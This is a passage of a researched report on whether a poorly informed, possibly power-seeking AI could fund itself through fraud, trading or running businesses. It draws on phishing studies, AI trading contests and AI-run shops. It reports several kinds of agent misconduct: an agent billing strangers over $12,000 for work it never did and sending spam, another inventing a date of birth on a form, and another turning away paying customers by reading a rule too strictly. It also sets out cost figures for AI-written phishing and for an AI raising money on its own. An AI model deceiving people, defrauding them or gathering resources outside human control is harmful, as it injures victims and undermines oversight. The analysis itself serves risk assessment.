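In one of Herley's examples, a success earns nine times what a failure costs. Given one person who would pay and one who wouldn't, the fraudster can tell which is which 90% of the time. If one person in ten would pay, his best plan is to pursue 82% of those who would, but this share falls to 34% if only one in a hundred would. He therefore finds 24 times fewer victims when they become ten times rarer. The effect is much larger when victims are already scarce. If a success earns 20 times what a failure costs, a fall from one victim in 100,000 people to one in a million cuts the number he finds about 3,500-fold.

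The model also supports critics who say that ignorance is expensive. Herley imagines a fraudster who overestimates the number of victims tenfold and the gain from each one fivefold, and who thinks he can pick them out 99% of the time when he manages 90%. This fraudster earns almost 7,000 times less than he expects. He could correct his beliefs by trial and error, but he needs many successes to learn what victims have in common, and he can't afford the failures until he has learned it. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds and each costs $20, a fraudster with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of running out of money before his first success.

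The essay *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?*, published by Cognition and Culture, objects that Herley had no data on success rates. In the collection of scam emails he cited, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries, but perhaps other stories earn more, and the Nigerian ones come from beginners copying an old formula. The essay also repeats a story about a victim who travelled to meet his "partners" and found one of them posing as a government minister. Fraudsters can stage such a meeting more easily at home, with accomplices they trust. On this account, they mention Nigeria because they have contacts there, not to put off sceptical readers. The objection casts doubt on Herley's explanation of the emails, but his arithmetic still applies to any fraud in which failures take effort.

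Similar reasoning may explain why most internet users come to no harm each year, even though many take few precautions. Florêncio and Herley point out in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) that a criminal who knew the name of someone's dog could occasionally get into that person's bank account. But learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the names are worth. A crime that works on some people can still lose money on average, and criminals who keep losing money have to stop.

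Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) argue in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* that criminals also delay developing new attacks because doing so takes a lot of initial work. An AI that could do this work easily might not wait as long.

### Frauds that need facts about one firm

Some fraudsters do collect situated knowledge, and they earn much more from each success. In business email compromise, a criminal typically poses as a manager or supplier and persuades an employee to send money to the wrong account. To do this, the criminal needs the kind of facts the clerk in the earlier example knew, such as who approves payments.

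The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records just over a million complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. The table below shows some of the main types of fraud, with the average loss calculated from the FBI's totals.

| Type of crime | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
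| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| Fake technical or customer support | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | $24,600 |
| Advance-fee fraud | 7,762 | $156 million | $20,100 |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 |

The average loss from business email compromise was more than 100 times that from phishing and spoofing, in which criminals impersonate a person or company the victim trusts. The gap may be partly due to classification, because the FBI can count a crime that starts with a phishing email under another heading. Success rates also can't be calculated from the totals, since few people report failed attempts. An unknown number of victims never report their losses either, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site.

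According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, researching individual targets is profitable only if criminals can see which targets are valuable and a few targets hold most of the value. Companies often meet both conditions, because outsiders can easily find out which ones are large. An AI that knows little would therefore be competing for small sums while better-informed criminals took the large ones.

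However, investment fraud earns almost as much per complaint, and fraudsters can begin it knowing nothing about the victim. In the most costly form, criminal groups contact strangers in bulk, win their trust over weeks or months and then persuade them to put money into fake cryptocurrency investments. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 people who had worked inside such groups, many of whom had been trafficked and forced to take part. One survivor explained that workers had to learn each person's job, family background and investment experience in the first few conversations, after which the team decided whether to continue. The victims therefore supplied the knowledge that the fraudsters lacked. Of the three views, this best fits the third, that an AI could learn what it needs along the way.

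These groups also seem to run little risk of a failure that ends their operation. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 0.05% of the perpetrators are ever caught, and Herley models the risk of arrest as negligible. But this safety comes partly from local knowledge, because the managers of the compounds where the groups work arrange protection from local authorities. A newcomer would have no such contacts. An AI would not need a building that the police could raid, but it would still have to get the money past the banks.

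### How much AI lowers the cost

AI can reduce the work of learning about each target, as well as talking to them. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 7,741 employees of a German university. The emails were part of the university's fraud-awareness training, so anyone who clicked a link reached a page of advice. AI models looked up public information about 3,310 of the employees and wrote each of them a personal email. About 10% of these employees clicked, compared with about 4% of those who received a generic email, whether a person or an AI had written it. A researcher with the same public information wrote another 100 personal emails, spending seven minutes on each, and 24% of the recipients clicked.

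The AI's emails cost about 3 cents each. If the researcher's time is worth $20 an hour, each click cost about $9.60 by hand and 30 cents with AI, which is about 32 times cheaper.

The difference between personal and generic emails may be smaller than these figures suggest, because most of the generic emails went to people the researchers had found nothing about online. Small comparison groups of employees who did have public information clicked on generic emails 3.3% to 7.6% of the time. The AI's results were probably lower because the university had warned everyone to expect fake emails and because the researchers used small models that they could run on their own hardware, which were much weaker than the best AI systems.

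More information about a person didn't help the AI. Employees with the most public information about them clicked only about half as often as the others, and Czybik and colleagues suspect that the models turned detailed profiles into vaguer emails. The researcher did much better with the same kind of information, so the AI's problem was partly that it used this information poorly. That is easier to fix than a lack of information, since better models could use the same facts more skilfully.

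Stronger models did about as well as people in a smaller trial, reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024). The 101 volunteers thought they had signed up for targeted marketing emails. The click rate was 54% for emails from the AI, 54% for emails by human experts and 12% for an ordinary scam email. Each group had only about 25 people, so the 54% rates could be off by about 20 percentage points in either direction. The AI profiled the wrong person in 4% of cases, the same mistake the GPT-4 agent made with the student in 2023. But the volunteers had told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field, which made them easier to identify.

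Each of these emails cost about 4 cents. Doing the same research and writing by hand took the team about 34 minutes per email. Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when criminals target many people.

But only one in 376 visitors to Storm's pharmacy tried to buy anything, and the average order was about $98. If 10% of people clicked on a personal email and then bought at that rate, each email would bring in about 2.6 cents, slightly less than the 3 cents it cost. This comparison is very rough, because the people and the offers were quite different, but it suggests that an email could get more than 3,000 times Storm's click rate and still lose money. Personal emails make more sense for frauds that earn thousands of dollars from each victim.

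The limit in Herley's model comes mostly from the work that follows a reply, and some evidence suggests that AI can do this work too. Gressel and colleagues had 22 people chat for a week with two partners. The participants believed both partners were human, but one was an AI. At the end, 46% did what the AI asked and 18% did what the human asked, or about ten people against four. The experiment was small and put no savings at risk, so it can't show how many people would have handed over their money. It also lasted only a week, so it can't show whether an AI could keep someone's trust for months.

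Gressel and colleagues also mapped a fraud operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff. They found that 87% of the staff did the early work of contacting people and winning their trust, which AI could readily take over. If AI did this work for free, and all the staff had cost the same, a failure would cost about 13% of what it did before. Herley's formulas then give a rough idea of how far AI could weaken his limit. Suppose again that a success earns 20 times what a failure used to cost. If one person in 100,000 would pay, the fraudster could pursue about 50 times as many victims as before, but he would still leave alone more than 99% of the people who would pay, because they would be too hard to find. If one person in a hundred would pay, he could pursue only about 70% more victims, because he was already pursuing half of them.

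These figures only illustrate the possible effect. The saving could be greater, because people who drop out early never take up the senior staff's time. It could be smaller, because AI costs money and other fraudsters using the same tools would compete for the same victims. If failed attempts cost nothing, the limit would disappear, and pursuing even the rarest victims would be profitable.

AI may also help fraudsters avoid having many emails blocked for the same reason, as so many of Storm's were. When Czybik and colleagues ran 3,949 of their emails through the university's commercial spam filter, it flagged only one. A filter can't rely on common text when thousands of emails are worded differently, but the study's emails reused the same sender names, which a filter could have learned to block. Defenders can use AI too. In tests by Heiding and colleagues, the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet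 recognised about 97% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 genuine ones, though 18 is too few to show how often it would block real business messages.

Fraudsters have already adopted AI. Former workers in the scam compounds told Gressel and colleagues that AI models were widely used there, including for translation. In 2025, the FBI counted 22,364 complaints related to AI, about 2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all losses. The true shares are probably higher, since victims often can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote to them. People in the compounds still chose the frauds and collected the money, so this is evidence that AI makes fraud cheaper, but it doesn't show that an AI could run a fraud alone.

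If an AI started a fraud on its own, its mistakes would be hard to distinguish from other fraudsters' mistakes. The FBI's complaint centre receives almost 3,000 complaints a day, and a clumsy message from an AI acting alone looks much like one from a criminal using AI.

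## Can a poorly informed trader make money in financial markets?

An AI that trades shares does not have to find victims or win anyone's confidence. 80,000 Hours lists investing and high-speed trading among the ways a power-seeking AI might raise money. Once somebody has opened an account for it, the AI can trade as often as it likes and quickly see the results. A broker has no reason to investigate a customer just for losing money. Trading therefore passes three of the four tests for a forgiving step. The fourth is that an attempt must cost little compared with what a success brings in. Spam can pass this test, but a trader who buys a share can usually lose about as much as he can gain.

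### Why uninformed traders lose on average

*Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) explains how ignorance costs a trader money. It describes a dealer who sells shares at one price and buys them at a slightly lower one. Some customers know more than the dealer about what a share is worth. They buy only when his price is too low and sell only when it is too high, so he loses money whenever he trades with them. Economists call this problem adverse selection. To stay in business, the dealer has to recover these losses from his other customers.

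Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either $90 or $110, with equal chance, and one trader in five knows which. The others are equally likely to buy or sell. If the share is worth $110, all the informed traders and half of the others want to buy, which makes 60% of all traders. If it is worth $90, only 40% want to buy. A request to buy is therefore evidence that the share is worth more, and it raises the probability of $110 from 50% to 60%. A dealer who only wants to break even will charge

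0.6 × $110 + 0.4 × $90 = $102.

By the same reasoning, he will pay $98 to anyone who wants to sell. The share is worth $100 on average, so an uninformed trader loses an average of $2 whether he buys at $102 or sells at $98. An informed trader gains $8. In 100 trades, the 80 uninformed traders lose a total of $160, and the 20 informed traders gain the same amount.

The uninformed trader is less likely to be ahead after many trades than after one. Each purchase is equally likely to gain him $8 or lose him $12, so his chance of being ahead is 50% after one trade, about 17% after ten trades in different shares, and about 2% after 100.

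An uninformed trader loses more when more of the other traders are informed. If half of them knew the share's value, the dealer would charge $105 and pay $95. But informed trading gradually reveals that value. In the first example, once purchases outnumber sales by ten, the dealer charges $109.77 and pays $109.49, and an uninformed trader loses less than 20 cents. An uninformed trader is therefore safest in shares that many people have already traded since the last important news.

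Grossman and Stiglitz showed in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that prices cannot reflect everything anyone knows when information is expensive. If they did, ignorant traders would be at no disadvantage, so nobody would pay for information, and prices could not reflect it. Some profit therefore has to remain for those who do the research. In their model, traders keep paying for information until its advantage only just covers its cost, so informed and uninformed traders end up equally well off.

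The uninformed traders in this model know that they are uninformed. They have learned how prices relate to value, and they take this into account when deciding how much to buy. An AI that knew little would do worse than these traders if it mistook its wide reading for an advantage over others in the market.

### How human traders have done

Barber and Odean (2000), in *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, studied 66,465 American households with accounts at a discount broker between 1991 and 1996. The market returned 17.9% a year, while the average household earned 16.4% after costs and the fifth that traded most earned 11.4%. At those rates, $10,000 would have grown over six years to about $26,900 in the market, but only $19,100 for the households that traded most.

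Trading costs caused most of the damage. Barber and Odean found that the average household earned 18.7% before costs, slightly more than the market. But buying a share and later selling it cost about 4% of its value. After costs, 43.4% of households still beat the market. Trading is much cheaper today, so an AI that chose shares no better than these households might roughly match the market if it held them for months or years, as most of the households did.

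Day traders, who buy and sell within a single day, do far worse. *The cross-section of speculator skill* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2014) used records of every trade on the Taiwan Stock Exchange from 1992 to 2006. In an average year, 277,000 people made day trades worth more than about $20,000 in total, and about 20% of them made a profit after costs. Less than 1% of all day traders could reliably profit from year to year.

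That small group had real skill. The 500 most successful traders of one year earned an average of 0.38% a day after costs the next year. They tended to concentrate on a few shares, and profitable traders did especially well around company earnings announcements. Their skill looks more like knowledge of particular companies at particular times than general knowledge. Taiwan taxed every sale at 0.3%, and Morningstar's *No, Casino Gambling Isn't More Lucrative Than Day Trading* notes that trading there in the 1990s cost much more than it does in the United States today. Lower costs would have made more traders profitable, but not those with a record of losses, who went on to lose another 0.12% a day even before costs.

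*Day Trading for a Living?* (Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti, 2019) followed everyone who began day trading in Brazilian equity futures (contracts whose value follows the stock market) between 2013 and 2015. Of those who traded for more than 300 days, 97% lost money, 1.1% earned more than the minimum wage and 0.5% earned more than a bank teller. Quantpedia's *Retail Day Trading is an Uphill Battle* gives figures from the same study showing that 29.8% of those who traded for a single day made a profit, compared with 3.0% of those who traded for more than 300 days. If each trade loses money on average, the chance of being in profit likewise falls as the number of trades grows.

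Even the top trader may have been lucky. In an earlier version of the paper, Chague and colleagues report that this trader made $310 a day on average, with a standard deviation of $2,560. Over 300 days, about one in 55 traders with no skill, no trading costs and the same standard deviation would do at least as well.

A later study, *As pandemias de COVID-19 e de day trade no Brasil* (Chague and Giovannetti, 2025), separates losses due to ignorance from the costs of trading. It found that 968,512 Brazilians who day traded futures between March 2020 and the end of 2023 lost 9.9 billion reais, or about 10,200 each, before any fees or taxes. All of that money went to the financial institutions on the other side of their trades. As a group, they lost money on 96% of trading days. No occupation made a profit on average, and doctors lost more than three times as much as the average trader, so general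 education doesn't seem to have protected traders.

These markets offer little support for the third view, that an AI could learn what it lacks along the way. TaxGuru's *SEBI Studies Retail Equity Derivatives Trading Trends FY25-FY26* (2026) reprints the Indian market regulator's finding that 87.7% of the 7.86 million people who traded derivatives (futures and similar contracts) in the year to March 2026 lost money. Experience did not help. According to NISM, an Indian institute that trains people for the securities industry, 91% of traders with one year of participation made losses, compared with 96.5% of those with four. An AI might learn faster, since it could study every trade without getting tired or defensive, but it would learn very little from a single result because prices move for so many reasons.

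### Contests between AI traders

The best-known test of AI traders is Alpha Arena, a contest in which models trade real money without human help. Its organiser, a laboratory called Nof1, wanted to know whether a language model could trade systematically with minimal guidance, as it explains in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. In the first season, in autumn 2025, six models each received $10,000 and the same instructions. They traded cryptocurrencies for a little over two weeks, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*.

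ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances.

| Model | Final balance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together, the six models lost about 30% of their money. A model that had made no trades at all would have come third.

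The next contest moved to American shares and ran from November 20 to December 3, 2025. *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a student research project, lists eight competing models. 80eight's *AI trading engines keep up their losing streak* (2026) reports that only Grok 4.20 finished with a profit.

Neither contest lasted long enough to show which models could trade well. Suppose a trader's skill is worth 10 percentage points a year more than an index, and luck moves the result up or down with a standard deviation of 20 points a year. After *T* years, skill has added about 10*T* points, while the standard deviation due to luck has grown to 20√*T*. For the same 80% chance of detecting a real difference as in the earlier test of two offers, skill has to be 2.8 times as large as the effect of luck, so

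*T* = (2.8 × 20 / 10)² ≈ 31 years.

After two weeks, skill would have added 0.4 points, while luck would typically have moved the result by about 4. If eight unskilled traders each had an even chance of making a profit and their results were independent, at least one would profit more than 99% of the time, so the winners may have won by luck. The size of the losses is more informative, because a trader can't lose half of its money in two weeks without taking very large risks. An AI that did this with its first $10,000 would have little money left to learn with.

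Other tests are longer or broader. *When Agents Trade* (2025) introduces Agent Market Arena, where AI agents trade several kinds of asset every day. It had been running for two months when the paper appeared, which by the same arithmetic is still far too short. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) has models manage portfolios at live prices, and it found a mismatch between their results on conventional tests and their financial competence. This fits the distinction between general and situated knowledge, since conventional tests mostly measure general knowledge.

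*LiveMACE* (2026) uses live markets more to study how agents work than to rank them by profit. It distinguishes giving an agent a resource, such as a lasting memory, from the agent using it well or benefiting from it. This matters for the third view because an AI that keeps perfect records of its trades may still draw the wrong lessons from them. The models in the 2025 contests are more than a year old, and current ones might trade better.

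### Why tests on past prices flatter AI

Decades of past prices are available, so researchers often run a backtest, in which a model makes decisions as if the date were earlier. But a language model's training text may describe what happened next. If a company collapsed in 2025 and the training text covers that year, the model can avoid the company's shares in a test set in 2024 without any skill at judging companies.

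The investment strategist Klement (2026), in *AI cannot pick stocks*, describes how a team at Tsinghua University tried to prevent this. The team removed everything that identified the companies, then had several models trade Chinese shares in a simulation running from the start of 2024 to April 10, 2026. Qwen 3.6 Plus made 85.3%, while an index of large Chinese companies returned 36.9%. Another model, Kimi, lost 24.2%. Qwen's lead over the index was about 16 percentage points a year. If luck again has a standard deviation of 20 points a year, it would take about 12 years to show that such a lead reflects skill. The best performer among several models has also probably been lucky.

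Knowledge of the future can also leak into a test through the choice of dates. EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* (2026) reports on agents that predicted how futures contracts would rank against one another. When the testers chose the practice-test days at random, agents scored more than 0.2 higher in practice tests than in private tests in 26 of 28 runs (a perfect score is 1). This is probably because an agent that has seen the days before and after a test day can partly guess what happened on that day. Keeping the days in order reduced the gap.

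If an AI planning to fund itself tested a worthless trading strategy on past prices, the strategy might look very profitable because the AI can't forget what it has read about how markets moved. Every copy of the AI would be misled in the same way, so they could all fail together. The AI could avoid this by testing its strategies with imaginary money at live prices, which costs almost nothing and risks no real money.

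An AI that matched the 0.38% daily advantage of Taiwan's top 500 day traders would have to practise for (2.8 × 2 / 0.38)² ≈ 217 trading days to confirm that advantage, given a standard deviation of 2% in daily results. A smaller advantage would take much longer to confirm. Free practice therefore mostly protects an AI from losing money by trading badly, and it would have saved four of the six models in Alpha Arena's first season a lot of money.

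### Starting a fortune and growing one

An investor who knows nothing about companies can still profit by buying an index fund, which holds stocks from a large part of the market. He trades rarely, so he loses very little to better-informed traders, and he gets a portion of whatever the companies earn. During the period Barber and Odean studied, he would have done better than most households that picked their own stocks.

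However, a small sum takes a long time to grow large this way. Even at 17.9% a year, which was an unusually good return, $1,000 takes about 42 years to become $1 million. At 7%, it takes 102 years. But an AI that already has $1 million can expect about $70,000 a year at 7%, enough to pay for a good deal of computing power.

A more impatient AI could gamble. In a fair game, a gambler with $1,000 has at most a one in 1,000 chance of reaching $1 million, however he bets, unless someone else covers his losses. Running many copies doesn't raise this limit, because a thousand copies with $1,000 each need $1 million to start with. Trading at a disadvantage lowers the odds further. Gambling makes more sense when people supply the money, as they do for many of the AIs in the *Rogue Replication Timeline*. A few of those AIs might become rich by luck, at the expense of the people who funded the others.

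The most promising way for an AI to do better is to read public news faster than other traders. Glosten and Milgrom note that their "informed" traders need not have inside information and may just be good at interpreting what everyone can see. Barber and colleagues suggest that Taiwan's successful day traders either had private information or reacted early to public announcements. *Can Individual Investors Beat the Market?* found that some Americans picked shares unusually well, including shares they were unlikely to have inside information about. But Barber and colleagues put those investors' advantage at only 0.05% a day before trading costs, which was not enough to cover the costs.

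Reading an announcement correctly also takes some current knowledge. If a company's profits rise by 10% when investors expected 15%, its share price will probably fall. An AI can look up published forecasts, so it could often make this comparison without knowing anyone at the company. Competition is the greater difficulty, because other firms' computers can make the same comparison. In India, SEBI found that firms using automated orders made 99% of the derivatives profits of foreign investors and of firms trading with their own money, although it counted a firm as using them if it placed just one in a year. Grossman and Stiglitz's model also implies that as AI makes the news cheaper to read, prices will reflect more of it, leaving less profit for newcomers.

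Starting capital would matter even to an AI with exceptional skill. If it could reinvest everything at the 0.38% a day that Taiwan's best traders earned, its money would grow to about 2.6 times as much each year. Turning $1,000 into $1 million would take more than seven years, while starting with $100,000 would cut that to less than two and a half. Trading could therefore increase the wealth an AI already had, but an AI with little money and no special knowledge would have to earn its starting capital some other way.

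## Can AI agents earn a living from ordinary work and business?

Lawful work is the most obvious way for an AI to earn its starting capital. A poorly informed AI that offered an honest service would lose sales by misjudging customers, but it would rarely give anyone a reason to investigate. It would also have to pay for the computing power it used, so it could support itself only if its sales covered that cost.

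Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, state the condition that an AI agent must meet to pay its own way. Over a week, say, its expected revenue E[*R*] has to be at least as large as its costs:

E[*R*] ≥ *M* + *T* + *S* + *F* + *W*.

Here *M* is the cost of running the AI model, *T* is the cost of outside tools, *S* covers servers and storage, *F* covers payment fees, and *W* is the cost of failed attempts. A shop also has to pay for stock, rent and staff. *W* matters most for an AI that knows little. An agent may use several dollars' worth of computing power on a job before the client rejects it, whereas an unanswered email costs a spammer almost nothing.

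### A shop in an office

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put a version of Claude in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with some baskets and an iPad for payment. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office chat system, while Andon Labs staff restocked the shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the shop lost money.

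Most of the mistakes came from weak judgement. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. It also charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and didn't change course when a customer pointed this out. After another employee explained that nearly all its customers qualified for its staff discount, it announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. People volunteered situated knowledge that Claudius failed to use, which is a problem for the view that an AI can learn what it lacks as it works.

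Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase in which Claudius, the AI agent running the shop, used newer models. Anthropic also gave it software for tracking customers, a display of what each item had cost, and instructions to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The shop then rarely lost money over a week. Because Anthropic changed the models and tools together, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the models, but Anthropic considers the required price and delivery checks among the most effective changes.

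A second AI that acted as chief executive was less useful. It refused over a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic notes that it shared many of the first AI's blind spots because both ran on the same model.

Even in the improved shop, Claudius needed a person's approval for every purchase, and staff had to rescue it from bad deals. In one, it was ready to lock in a price for onions months in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids. That law is public, so Claudius failed to apply general knowledge. It also remained easy to manipulate. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* talked an AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock. Any AI that sells to strangers is likely to face similar attempts.

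### Shops that pay rent and wages

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened two larger businesses. One of them, Andon Market, is a shop in San Francisco run by Luna, an agent based on Claude. Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human staff greet customers and fill the shelves (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). The shop started with $100,000 and had $60,000 left five months later, with revenue far below the cost of running the AI. If it keeps losing $8,000 a month, it will run out of money in less than eight months, but Andon Labs signed a three-year lease.

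A visiting reporter found board games, soap dispensers, a few snacks and no other customers. One of the clerks felt that he was almost running the shop himself, with an AI that had a checklist. Luna may not know what people in that neighbourhood want to buy. In *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*, one of Andon Labs' founders offers another explanation, that Luna can do each of the necessary tasks but may lack the more strategic ability to combine them into a profitable business. The two causes are hard to tell apart from outside, but Luna had five months of sales records and experienced staff to ask, so if it only lacked knowledge, it had a good chance to learn.

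The other business is a café in Stockholm run by Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini. Mona began well. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. These tasks have published procedures, so general knowledge helps a lot with them.

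The daily running of the café went worse. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that the baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where the staff warned that they would probably explode. This mistake came from a lack of situated knowledge, since anyone who had stood in the kitchen would have known there was no stove. Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. A member of Andon Labs' staff blamed such orders on the model's limited memory, because it could no longer see what it had already bought.

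These errors cost the café much less than the shortage of customers did. *The barista is human* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reports that by May the café had sold about $5,700 worth of food and drink and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, although much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs. In November, most days still brought fewer than ten purchases. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that on many of those days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. At an assumed $6 each, ten purchases bring in $60, which would not pay one barista for a full day.

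The café gets less help from its owners than Project Vend did. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) mentions a woman from Andon Labs who lives nearby and looks after the till and the technical side, but rarely visits. Andon Labs cites high rents and wages, and expects both businesses to become profitable as models improve, according to technews's Japanese summary of its views, *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (2026). Many cafés run by people also lose money in their first months, so the losses alone don't prove that a human manager would have done better.

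### Online businesses without rent

An online business needs no premises and few staff, which should suit an AI better. In September 2026, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* described a trial in which seven agents each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue. They had spent $360 on transactions and used about $2,800 worth of computing power, an average of about $400 per agent, which was more than each had started with.

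Almost all the agents chose to sleep most of the time, one of them for more than 40 hours without a break. Others did harm. One, based on the model Qwen 3.8, sent so many unsolicited emails that service providers blocked it. It then billed strangers over $12,000 for work it had not done, and Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. Another agent emailed so many job seekers that one of them complained in public. This all happened within three days and earned the agents nothing. The cause was weak judgement, since a person with ordinary business sense would know that strangers don't pay for work they never ordered.

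In a larger trial by Andon Labs, the newest models invented and ran 15 businesses themselves, and all 15 lost money, according to the company's *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Three models started five businesses each on November 30, 2026, with $1,000 per business, and ran them for 77 hours, according to Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026). Andon Labs gave every business a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments and a website, but did not allow the agents to contact strangers uninvited.

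| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

The losses don't include the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it did the least. It spent little on advertising and read a rule about delivery within 24 hours so strictly that it turned away customers who wanted to pay.

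Claude Fable 5.2 found real demand, mainly for same-day funeral programmes and for energy reports that builders need for permits, but it spent too much to find each customer. All 12 sales came through Google ads, and 1.7% of the people who clicked on Claude's ads bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. Claude's five businesses took in $698 and lost $1,013, which means they spent about $1,711. At a 4% rate and the same average price, they would have taken in about $1,640 and lost about $70, not counting the cost of the model or of fulfilling the extra orders.

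That is close to breaking even, and three days is a short trial. A new business pays for its website and first advertisements before it can learn which advertisements work. Claude's low rate may also have had little to do with ignorance, because a website that opened the day before has no reviews or regular customers.

### What caused the losses

Several of these losses had more than one cause, so sorting them takes some guesswork.

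| Loss | Likely main cause | Have newer models removed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend sold goods below cost | Judgement | Largely, with the help of better tools |
| Project Vend accepted bad deals from customers | Judgement | Not by December 2025 |
| Andon Market stocked things few people bought | Situated knowledge and judgement | Not by September 2026 |
| The café bought eggs it couldn't cook | Situated knowledge | Unclear |
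| The café bought far too many gloves | Memory | Unclear |
| Bottleneck Labs' agents slept or sent spam | Judgement | Unclear |
| GPT-6.2 Astra turned customers away | Judgement | No, this is one of the newest models |
| Claude Fable 5.2 paid too much for each customer | Situated knowledge or lack of reputation | No, this is one of the newest models |

Poor judgement caused more of the losses than missing knowledge did, which is a problem for both sides of the argument about early steps. Claudius failed even after customers had told it the local facts, whereas critics expect an AI to fail because it doesn't know them. An agent that sits idle for 40 hours or turns buyers away also makes few of the repeated attempts that defenders expect to make up for ignorance.

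The table does not list the rule that only people can hold certain accounts, because the organisers supplied the accounts, but the rule still hindered the agents. GPT-6.2 Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Claude refused to enter a false date of birth on a sign-up form, while Gemini 4 Neon twice made one up. A misaligned AI might be just as willing to lie, but it would then depend on nobody checking.

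### Why simulated shops make money

AI agents look much more capable in simulated businesses. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs an imaginary vending machine for a year. Suppliers may overcharge or cheat it, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The best score had been rising by about $822 a month. In the original version of the test, a model first beat the human baseline in May 2025.

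Yet GPT-6.2 Astra, from the same family as the leader in the simulation, sold nothing in the real trial. The simulation gives each model a machine in a fixed place and calculates its sales from the price, season, weather and day of the week. The best models do well largely by finding cheap suppliers and negotiating with them. They don't have to find out what people want or persuade anyone to visit, which the shop, the café and the online businesses all struggled to do. This fits the point that prices help a newcomer more with buying than with selling.

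Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, built small simulated worlds in which six agents had to earn the energy they used but did not have to find customers. Each agent started with 38 units of energy and lost 3 a day, plus 0.08 each time it called the model. Three cybersecurity tasks were available each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units.

In the main experiment, 12 such worlds, the agents made 18,349 calls over 791 agent-days (one agent active for one day). Their costs came to about

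791 × 3 + 18,349 × 0.08 ≈ 3,841 units,

but they earned only 944, about a quarter of that. There was enough work available. Six agents used about 29 units a day between them, while the three tasks together paid 70. The agents solved only 62 tasks in all, so they ran short because they completed too little of the work on offer. The prices in these worlds are artificial, and the main purpose of the experiment was to study how agents trade and share power. It does show that an agent can go broke even when paid work arrives every morning.

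### An agent that pays its own way

Qu and colleagues use the term "self-sovereign agent" for an AI that keeps itself running without human involvement. They describe four levels of independence. At the first, a person pays for everything. At the second, the agent earns enough to cover its costs but still depends on a particular server or account that somebody can shut down. At the third, it can also pay for copies of itself on other machines. At the fourth, it can change its own methods when the market or the rules change.

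In Qu and colleagues' best example of an agent earning money, the agent wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or at most about 10 cents per post. They report its income but not its costs, so we can't tell whether it reached the second level. They mention that one cheap model costs about $1 an hour to run. An agent using it day and night would spend about $168 a week, leaving about $32 of the $200 for everything else.

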